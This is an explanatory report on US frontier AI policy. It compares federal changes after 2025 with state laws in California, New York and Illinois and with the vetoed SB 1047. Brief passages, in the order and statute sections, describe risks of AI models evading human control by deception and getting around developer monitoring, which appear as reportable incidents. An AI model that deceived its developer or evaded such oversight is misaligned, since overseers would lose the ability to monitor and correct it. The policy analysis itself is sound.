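# State frontier AI laws after 2025 as a test of whether the 2024 election caused the retreat from AI safety policy

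## What is the partisan-turnover explanation?

The partisan-turnover explanation is the claim that the United States federal government retreated from frontier AI safety policy because the November 2024 election put an alliance of Trump-aligned Republicans and technology investors in charge of federal AI policy. Frontier AI safety policy means the government rules and institutions that deal with catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models, such as help with making biological weapons, large-scale automated cyberattacks, or systems that escape human control. The federal government began to build such policy in 2023, under President Joe Biden, and reversed much of it in 2025, under President Donald Trump. The alliance did not govern California, New York or Illinois, which have all since passed frontier AI laws, so the states offer a way to check the claim.

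Under these state laws, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The number of operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a regulator can count them before anyone has tested the finished model. The 10^26 threshold comes from Biden-era federal policy.

### What the federal government built

AI safety was a mainstream concern in Washington in 2023. Even OpenAI openly favored licensing for powerful models that year, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Congress passed no licensing law, and President Biden acted alone, signing Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on October 30, 2023.

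Biden's order dealt with what it called dual-use foundation models. These had at least tens of billions of parameters, were useful across many contexts, and were skilled enough at dangerous tasks to pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples of such tasks were making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws across a wide range of targets, and evading human control by deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards against misuse.

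Companies that built such models, or planned to, had to report continually to the federal government on their current and planned training activities and the security around them. They also had to report who held the model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), how those weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behavior. The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidelines for those tests. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too.

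Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. A company had to report alarming test results, but the reporting provision gave Commerce no power to block a release.

The other piece was the AI Safety Institute, which Commerce set up within NIST. The institute had no power to compel developers to act. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes its work as understanding and defining the risks of AI systems and offering guidance on reducing them.

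### What changed in 2025

Republicans announced the reversal before the election, in a July 2024 platform that promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Trump kept the promise on his first day in office, January 20, 2025, with Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Biden's AI order was one of 78 actions it revoked, and its preamble contains complaints about diversity programs, the border and climate rules but does not mention AI. The director of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation told Fortune (2025) that by that week agencies had already frozen the work they had begun under Biden's order.

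Trump gave his reasons three days later in Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas." According to the Benton Institute's digest of the order, also titled *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, he made American "dominance" in AI the goal of policy and gave his advisers 180 days to prepare the next steps. One of the officials responsible was the investor David Sacks, in the new post of Special Advisor for AI and Crypto.

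On February 11, 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, whereas an earlier summit had been about AI safety. He also said that the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). More than 60 nations signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025).

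On June 3, 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of regulation "under the guise of national security." But the statement also directed CAISI to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead evaluations of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. MacKenzie's notice for Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted the view that the core mission was continuing under a new name, thanks to bipartisan support. Whatever Lutnick intended, the renaming is therefore weak evidence of a retreat from AI safety policy.

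The last step of the series, America's AI Action Plan, came out on July 23, 2025. In it, the White House attacked "red tape and onerous regulation" and turned its attention to the states. CSIS highlights the plan's recommendations that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related funding, and that the Federal Communications Commission examine whether those rules interfere with its own work. The plan also called for research on controlling AI systems and for government evaluation of national security risks in frontier models, though CSIS found few details on how the administration would carry this out.

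The federal retreat was real but narrower than it sounded in the speeches. Frontier developers no longer had a binding duty to report, but government testing continued on a voluntary basis. The federal government also became hostile to anyone else who might regulate.

### Who made up the tech-right coalition

Journalists call the investors and founders in this alliance the "Tech Right." The Washington Examiner's *Tech shifts right, somewhat, but minus the Old Guard’s views on trade* counts Sacks, Elon Musk and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen among them. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* adds the investor Peter Thiel and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas. "Tech-right coalition" here means these people and the Trump-aligned Republicans who worked with them on federal AI policy from January 2025.

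They came to power by backing Trump. Fast Company's *How Biden's AI policies pushed some Silicon Valley bigwigs toward Trump* reported in 2024 that Andreessen, Musk and the investor Joe Lonsdale had pledged to support him, and that he had promised a hands-off approach to AI. Sacks was a host of *All-In*, a podcast by venture capitalists. Fortune (2025) wrote that their support began Trump's alliance with Silicon Valley. The podcast co-hosted the event where the administration unveiled its Action Plan. Musk became an adviser to Trump.

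Their aims overlapped but were not identical. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz also wanted deregulation in health care, education and housing, according to Disconnect, a newsletter hostile to them. Musk objected to "woke AI," systems that in his view reflect liberal biases. In Paris, Vance argued that the companies asking most loudly for safety rules are often already ahead, and that the rules may protect them from challengers. A person can hold that view and still think the risks are real, but in practice it made every request for regulation from a large developer look suspect.

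The coalition included only part of the technology industry and part of the Republican Party. The New York Review of Books judged in 2024 that Trump's supporters remained a minority among technology elites, and noted that most of them had once opposed him. Transformer contrasts the party's technologists with populists such as Steve Bannon and Tucker Carlson, who distrust the AI industry.

### The case for the explanation

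The argument starts from the fact that federal policy on frontier AI had no statute behind it, so it lasted only as long as a president wanted it to. Republicans promised to end the policy, won the 2024 election, and ended it on inauguration day. President Trump then gave the AI portfolio to an investor who had supported him, and the policy that followed matched what such investors had asked for. If Kamala Harris, Biden's vice president, had won instead, the reporting duty would very probably have stayed in force. This explanation does not require that the public had stopped worrying about AI or that the risks had come to look smaller.

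Several writers have argued parts of this explanation. The day after the Action Plan appeared, Fortune (2025) wrote that Andreessen's belief in rapid, unhindered development "has now almost entirely displaced" the people who had worked on AI ethics and safety under Biden. Public Notice's *The tech industry will come to regret its embrace of Trump* names Sacks as the man driving the administration's AI policy. Admirers of the new administration also credit it with the change. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes the Paris speech as the moment the debate changed.

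Michael Toscano, of the conservative Institute for Family Studies, gave the most pointed version of this explanation in Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. He said Trump's policy is unpopular "because his primary adviser is a representative of Big Tech" whose interests conflict with those of the president's voters. Toscano blames a faction rather than the whole Republican Party. The distinction matters because a Republican governor who owes nothing to Sacks or Andreessen is outside that faction.

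These passages all describe who took over and what they believed. None of them states the other claim the explanation needs, that frontier safety policy would have survived, or grown, under a Democratic president. That claim is a reconstruction. It is much safer to assume that Biden's existing order would have survived than that Congress would have passed a new frontier safety law, since it passed none while he was in office either.

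In the R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order*, Adam Thierer, a fellow there, blames Biden's order itself, which he says "quickly politicized this issue" and derailed bipartisan momentum for legislation. If he is right, Biden's decision to act by executive order helped cause the repeal, and the election provided the opportunity for it. Leicht, in *The Devil You Know*, also faults the safety movement for overreach and hasty political alliances, but he thinks the coalition's own needs mattered more than people realize. The Republican Party had no AI safety senators, so Sacks could attack safety advocates without starting a fight inside his own party. Similar attacks on people who worry about jobs or children's mental health would have lost him allies.

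### The rival explanations

The general-retreat explanation holds that political support for frontier safety policy fell regardless of who governed. CSIS comes closest to this view when it observes that safety "has faded to the background" of policy language both in the US and abroad, where Americans don't vote. Business groups welcomed the change. Richards (2025), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, called Vance's speech "a much-needed paradigm shift." But CSIS also finds that safety is central to the new state bills, which is hard to reconcile with a general loss of support, and the speech Richards praised was by a Republican. Neither source argues that the same thing would have happened under Harris. Nobody seems to have explicitly defended the strict form of the explanation, but it has a good first piece of evidence. California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047,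 the most ambitious state bill, in September 2024, more than a month before the election.

According to the industry-pressure explanation, developers and investors weakened safety policy wherever anyone proposed it, under either party. There is reporting of such pressure under each party. Fortune (2026) reports that technology billionaires persuaded Trump to postpone an AI executive order in May 2026. CSIS describes "fierce opposition" to a requirement for outside evaluation in New York's frontier bill, which lawmakers in that Democratic state then removed. Neither source attributes both cases to a single cause. At the federal level, this explanation is also hard to separate from partisan turnover because some of the investors who lobbied the White House were also in the coalition, but the two explanations can be distinguished where Democrats govern.

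The events explanation holds that policy responds mainly to new AI capabilities, accidents and attacks, and only secondarily to elections. CSIS again comes closest to this view, without fully endorsing it. It calls the administration's deregulatory stance "still firm" but argues that the stance "has its limits," which show when a model crosses a capability threshold that existing voluntary frameworks did not anticipate. Its example is Mythos, an Anthropic model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities. The model's restricted release in April 2026 led the White House to consider government review of models before release. The order Trump issued in June was voluntary, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds some of the order's tasks similar to those in the Biden order he had revoked.

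### Why states can act at all

States can regulate AI developers without federal permission. The Constitution gives Congress particular powers and leaves the states a general power to protect their residents' health, safety and welfare, which they use to license doctors and set building codes. A state can use the same power to require a company that does business there to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk.

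The main limit is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Congress can preempt by saying so in a statute, and courts sometimes find preemption where a state law conflicts with a federal one. Congress can displace a whole field of state law, or only the state laws that are weaker than the federal one, which is called floor preemption. It can also impose a moratorium, which bars states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium in 2025 and dropped it. A president cannot preempt state law merely by stating a policy and must rely on a valid federal law, so the repeal of Biden's order did not change the states' legal powers.

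A second limit on state laws applies even when Congress has not acted. Courts read the Constitution's grant of power over interstate commerce as a bar on state laws that discriminate against trade from other states or burden it too heavily. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump's December order against state AI laws, relies on this idea when it objects that some of them "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders." Courts would have to decide whether that is true of each law.

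It is easiest to tell who holds power in a state when one party has a trifecta, meaning the governorship and both chambers of the legislature. Democrats held trifectas in California, New York and Illinois when those states passed their frontier laws, so neither Trump's party nor the tech-right coalition could block a bill there by itself. In Michigan, where a similar bill is pending, the governor is a Democrat and each party controls one chamber, so a failure would be harder to attribute to any one group. Republican trifectas are the hardest to interpret, because Republican legislators may side with either Sacks or Bannon.

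## What should the states show if the explanation is right?

The four explanations imply different things about what states did after January 2025. The predictions need to come before the evidence because a determined reader could make almost any set of laws fit any explanation after the fact. The table states each explanation in a strict form, though several could be partly true at once.

| Explanation | Democratic-led states after January 2025 | Republican-led states | Strictness of what passes | Federal policy if the coalition stays but events change | Federal policy after the coalition loses Congress |
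|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan turnover | Frontier bills keep advancing and some become law | Bills fail where leaders side with the coalition and may pass where they do not | Holds steady or rises in Democratic-led states | Little change | Congress advances frontier bills and the president resists |
| General retreat | Few bills pass and support falls below its 2024 level | The same | Falls everywhere | Little lasting change | Little change |
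| Industry pressure | Bills pass only after legislators drop the duties developers most dislike | The same | Low everywhere, close to what developers already do | Moves only as far as the leading developers accept | New bills appear but lose their costliest duties |
| Events | Bills advance after new capabilities or serious incidents | The same | Rises after incidents | Tightens | Little change from the election itself |

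New laws in Democratic-led states would refute the general-retreat explanation, but they would not decide between partisan turnover and events, since we would expect such laws under either. If the coalition in power in Washington tightens federal policy after a dangerous model appears, that would favor events over partisan turnover, because the same people would still be in power. The industry-pressure explanation differs from the others mostly in how strict we should expect state laws to be, so counting laws would miss the difference.

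Evidence for the last column will start arriving in 2027. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and the new members take over on January 3, according to Yeni Şafak's *Democrats expand House control as more midterm races called*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Trump can still veto bills, and overriding him takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. So even if the partisan-turnover explanation is entirely right, new bills are more likely than new laws. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), finds bipartisan support for frontier safety bills but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

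Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on November 19, after the election, Trahan released an outline that would let stricter state laws survive. Obernolte had not signed on by December 1. The timing fits partisan turnover, but an outline from one sponsor is still far from being federal policy.

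### The before-and-after comparison

The test compares two changes over the same period: how federal policy changed once the coalition took over, and how policy changed in states it did not govern. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Written out:

effect of the coalition = (federal policy after − federal policy before) − (state policy after − state policy before)

Suppose, for illustration, that we score frontier policy by counting the binding duties on developers, then subtract the change in Democratic-led states from the federal change. If the federal government dropped one duty and those states changed nothing, the result is −1 − 0 = −1, and the whole federal loss is attributed to the coalition. If those states also dropped one duty, the result is −1 − (−1) = 0, as the general-retreat explanation predicts.

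Subtracting the change in state policy from the change in federal policy should remove the effect of anything that influenced both, such as new models or a shift in public opinion. That works only if federal policy would have followed the same path as state policy had Harris won, which nobody can observe. The usual check is whether the two moved together for years beforehand, but frontier AI bills hardly existed before 2024, so there is almost no earlier record. Federal policy also rested on an executive order, which is easier to end than a state statute. The direction of each change is therefore safer to interpret than its size.

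One can also compare Democratic-led states with Republican-led ones, with the advantage that both are passing or rejecting the same kind of law. But a party difference would be unsurprising even without a coalition. Grumbach, in *From Backwaters to Major Policymakers*, studied 16 issue areas and found that policy had varied increasingly between states since the 1970s. DellaVigna and Kim (2022), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, found that in the last two decades states have tended to adopt policies from states controlled by the same party, even after accounting for voters' politics.

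If frontier laws passed only in Democratic-led states, that might just reflect how American states now divide by party on new policies. The evidence that the coalition caused the retreat would be stronger if Republican-led states differed from one another, with bills failing where the coalition's allies had influence and passing elsewhere.

### Three outcomes to measure

Enactment means that a bill becomes law and requires developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents, as defined in each law, to a state authority within a set time. California, New York and Illinois have full laws by this measure. Connecticut does not, because its legislators took only whistleblower protections from the California and New York model (Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). Counting every AI law would be misleading because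 Brennen found that very few of the 109 that states had enacted by July 1, 2026 dealt with frontier models. The laws covered subjects from companion chatbots to health insurance.

Strictness here means which duties a law places on developers and who checks that they comply. Comparing laws clause by clause is better than scoring them, because there is no agreed way to weigh incident reports against an outside audit. California legislators, for example, added a requirement for outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final text, CSIS found, while Illinois legislators made it a firm duty. A state can pass a law and still be retreating if legislators first remove most of the bill's duties. CSIS also found that the strictest state bills failed while more moderate ones passed, which could reflect industry pressure or ordinary compromise.

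The remaining measure, votes by party, is the share of each party's legislators who supported a bill on final passage. In a trifecta the majority can pass a bill alone, so enactment doesn't show whether the minority supported it. Sponsorship is a poorer guide than votes because the result depends on which sponsors are counted. Brennen found sponsors from both parties on 32 percent of the AI laws enacted in 2025 and 31 percent in the first half of 2026, but on only 11 and 7 percent when he counted primary sponsors alone.

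A vote's value as evidence also depends on what legislators were deciding. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but a senator could have joined that majority out of concern for states' rights or children without wanting any rule for frontier models.

### Federal pressure on the states

The coalition could still influence Democratic-led states, even though it didn't control them. Trump's December 2025 order created a task force to sue over state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money in BEAD, the federal broadband grant program. If a Democratic governor weakens a bill to avoid a lawsuit, the coalition has caused a retreat in a state meant to show what happens without the coalition. This spillover would make the coalition's effect look smaller than it was, and the result could be mistaken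 for a general retreat.

Something like this may have happened in Colorado, another Democratic-led state. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The replacement is much narrower. But legislators had argued about the original act for years, so the lawsuits may not be why they replaced it. The original act also dealt with algorithmic discrimination, not frontier models.

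The national figures are inconclusive. Brennen found that 29 states had enacted AI laws by July 1, 2026, down from 39 a year earlier, which looks like a chilling effect. But 61 percent of Republican trifectas and 69 percent of Democratic ones had enacted them, a small gap if the cause was a Republican president's campaign against state AI laws. BEAD funding doesn't explain much either. States without a new AI law had an average of $920.9 million in BEAD funding, compared with $742.2 million for states with one, but moving California alone into the second group, as Brennen expected to do by the end of the year, would give that group the higher average.

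He thinks the pressure may have changed the content of laws more than their number. Legislators turned toward child safety and data centers, which Trump's order had listed as subjects the federal government should leave to the states.

A veto from before the election helps test the explanation, because the coalition did not yet hold federal power. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so the task force could not have caused his decision.

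### States that act because Washington withdrew

Federal policy can also push states toward regulation. Bulman-Pozen (2014), in *Partisan Federalism*, argued that competition between polarized parties leads state officials to enact laws the federal government has rejected. Miras and Rouse (2021), in *Partisan Misalignment and the Counter-Partisan Response*, tested a similar idea on state policy from 1974 to 2019. They found that states controlled by either party move policy further in that party's direction when the other party has more control in Washington. The effect was modest for Republican-controlled states and much larger for Democratic-controlled ones, and it appeared only after the mid-1990s.

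This makes substitution a serious problem for the test. If California passed SB 53 partly because Trump had revoked Biden's order, the law is an effect of the election, and California no longer shows what would have happened without the election. In the scoring example, Democratic-led states would gain a duty while the federal government lost one. Subtracting the states' change from the federal change gives −1 − 1 = −2, so the coalition would appear to have removed twice as much policy as the federal government had. Even with substitution, the election would still be the cause of the federal retreat, but the new state laws would be weaker evidence of steady support for safety policy.

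States may instead be filling a gap that Trump did not create, since Congress had not acted under Biden either. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, argued in December 2026 that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted.

The timing helps to tell the two apart. Biden's order was still in force when California's legislature passed the bill that Newsom vetoed, so legislators there wanted a state law before there was any federal withdrawal to make up for. A change in federal policy without a change of government would provide another check. If the Trump administration tightened frontier policy, substitution would look likely if Democratic-led states then lost interest, and less likely if they carried on.

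### Which states acted, and how few

California is hard to generalize from because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. Its legislators have unusual power over the industry but also more to lose if companies leave. The companies are important local employers, so a governor will hear their objections. Some of these influences favor regulation and others discourage it, but none depends on who is president.

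A California law also makes the next state's law easier to pass, since a developer that already publishes a safety framework can use much the same document elsewhere. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) studied antismoking policy in the 675 largest US cities and found that cities learned from earlier adopters, competed economically with their neighbors, imitated larger cities and responded to coercion by state governments. If New York and Illinois learned from California or imitated it, the three laws are closer to one decision copied twice than to three separate decisions. A similar law in a Republican-controlled state with few developers would be more informative than another copy in a large Democratic state.

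The states that acted were not a random sample, either. *Top-Down Federalism* (McCann, Shipan and Volden, 2015) examined state antismoking laws between 1975 and 2000 and found that hearings and bills in Congress spurred states to act only where the legislature was professional and advocates were strong. Elsewhere, legislators may take activity in Washington as a sign that they can leave the subject alone. A professional legislature meets regularly, pays its members relatively well and employs a large staff. The paper gives California and Michigan as examples of states with professional legislatures, and New Hampshire and South Dakota as examples of states without them.

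If states need expert staff and organized advocates to pass frontier laws, a comparison by party could credit Democrats with an effect of those resources. The evidence that resources matter is mixed. The journal version of *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, which covers many kinds of policy over seven decades, found that measures of state capacity did not predict which states would originate new policies. McCann and her colleagues looked at how states react to a national debate on one subject, so both findings could be correct.

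The best way to deal with selection would be to compare the same bill under different party control. Utah's 2026 bill comes close, with much the same duties as California's but in a state with a Republican trifecta. The match is imperfect because Utah's legislative session is far shorter than California's, so a bill can run out of time there without anyone defeating it.

Three full laws are very few for any comparison. A single Republican governor's signature would change the result, and all three laws could have passed in Democratic trifectas by chance. Roll-call votes provide more data, but legislators in the same party tend to follow the same leaders, so their votes are not independent. The count should include failed bills as well as those that passed. A change in federal policy under the same government is especially valuable evidence because it doesn't depend on counting states.

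Democrats won full control of six additional states in November 2026, Lau and colleagues report, which will provide more test cases. If frontier bills that had stalled in those states advance in 2027, they will have done so after party control changed while the state, its legislature and its local industry stayed largely the same.

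## What do the state laws require, and are they weaker than the bill vetoed in 2024?

California, New York and Illinois now have frontier laws that share most of their wording, and all three are weaker than SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that their models did not cause mass harm, and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. The laws that passed instead require each developer to write, publish and follow its own safety rules, and to report serious incidents to the state. Illinois will also require an annual outside audit from 2028. Developers still have more legal duties now than in 2024, when no state had a frontier law.

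### What California's SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 "a stricter version of the new law," which is true of most but not all of SB 1047's provisions.

SB 53's duties depend on the size of the developer. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. Later fine-tuning counts toward the 10^26-operation threshold for a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties and all of the civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A start-up that spent $150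 million training a frontier model but earned little would have to publish basic facts about the model and report incidents, though the Attorney General could not seek a civil penalty if it failed to.

SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if it is both material and foreseeable, and if a frontier model could help to kill or seriously injure over 50 people, or to cause property damage above $1 billion, in one incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere, and a fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

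SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework on ten subjects and comply with it. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model has become capable enough to be dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also cover how the developer protects unreleased model weights from theft and manages the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight. SB 53 lets the developer set the thresholds and decide how good the safeguards must be. The developer must review the framework every year. It may weaken the framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

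Any frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the release date, intended uses, restrictions on use and a few similar facts. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that developers often publish with a new model, can serve as the report. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

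Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

**Incident reports.** Four kinds of event are critical safety incidents:

- harm that results from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
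- theft of model weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Any frontier developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

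**Whistleblowers.** The law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a violation, or about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

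Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish a required document, report an incident, or follow its own framework, or if it makes materially false or misleading statements about its risks or compliance. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time.

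### The five texts compared

New York's RAISE Act has two versions. The legislature passed the first, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 after negotiating chapter amendments, which are changes the legislature passes after a bill is signed. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the June version and replaces it with a law that repeats much of SB 53 word for word.

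Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The SB 1047 provisions below come from AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE as passed (June 2025) | RAISE as amended (2026) | Illinois SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
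| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | More than 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs; also some models copied from these | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Duty to test before release | Yes | Only as the developer's own framework provides | Through a mandatory protocol that describes the tests in detail | Only as the framework provides | Only as the framework provides |
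| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | No | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | No | No |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; damages and court orders as well as penalties | Civil penalties | Civil penalties and court orders | Civil penalties | Civil penalties |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
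| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General; a new state office for registration | Attorney General |

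### What California and New York gave up

The most important SB 1047 provision missing from the state laws is its ban on dangerous releases. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or enable a "critical harm." It defined critical harm as mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes committed by a model with little human supervision; or other harms of similar severity.

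SB 1047's ban and its duty of reasonable care would have let a court decide whether a developer's precautions were good enough, partly by comparing them with those of companies with similarly powerful models. Under SB 53, a court can ask whether the developer followed its own framework and told the truth about it. If a company's framework sets a very lax threshold for help with biological weapons and the company releases a model that passes, it has complied with SB 53, but under SB 1047 the Attorney General could have argued that the release was illegal.

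SB 1047 would also have required developers to assess a model before release and to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. SB 53 has no separate duty to test. It requires a developer to describe how it assesses dangerous capabilities and then follow that description, so the developer decides how demanding the duty is.

SB 53 omits several other parts of SB 1047. Before training a model, a developer would have needed to be able to promptly halt the training and every copy of the model that it controlled. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations on auditing and on which models the law covered. SB 53 has no such board, and the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions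 to the legislature each year.

A less obvious loss is the narrower definition of an incident. SB 1047 would have covered events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including the theft of model weights and the critical failure of safety controls, even if no one was hurt. RAISE as passed in June 2025 had a similar list. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a theft of weights is reportable only if it results in death or injury. If criminals copied the weights of a model that could design a pathogen, SB 1047 would have given the developer 72 hours to report the theft. Today the developer would owe California no incident report unless someone was harmed. The narrower definition matters more than the difference between a 72-hour and a 15-day deadline, because a report required only after someone is harmed comes too late to serve as a warning.

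The maximum penalties also fell sharply. SB 1047 capped them at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those limits were $10 million and $30 million, the same figures that New York's legislature wrote into RAISE in June 2025. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, regardless of the model's size. However, SB 1047 applied its percentage penalties only to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that only failed to publish a document might have faced a court order under SB 1047 but not that fine, whereas it can owe up to $1 million under SB 53.

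SB 53 is stricter in a few other respects. It requires regular summaries of risks from internal use, and it lists deception by a model as a reportable event. It also has no minimum training cost, so it covers any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, however little the training cost. The comparison on whistleblowers is mixed. SB 1047 would have protected all employees, including contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risks. SB 53's new protections apply only to employees who work on risk, although others can still use California's general whistleblower law.

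New York gave up less than California because the bill its legislature passed required less to begin with. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act omits the whistleblower protections and outside audit of earlier drafts, but both were already missing from the bill that passed in June. The chapter amendments removed the release ban and the duty to put appropriate safeguards in place. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90% and removed the Attorney General's express power to seek a court order.

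In exchange, New York got a permanent regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services that the large developers pay for. Developers must file a disclosure statement naming their major owners before they can operate a frontier model in the state. The office can also write rules, and may consider requiring more reporting and publication than the statute does. New York can therefore tighten disclosure without new legislation, though the rulemaking clause does not mention blocking a release.

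### What Illinois added back

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the definitions, requirements and enforcement of the three state laws nearly identical, apart from the Illinois audit. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the audit has "no analog in California or New York law." Most of the Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit provisions begin on January 1, 2028, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). Audits would have started two years earlier under SB 1047, the bill vetoed in 2024.

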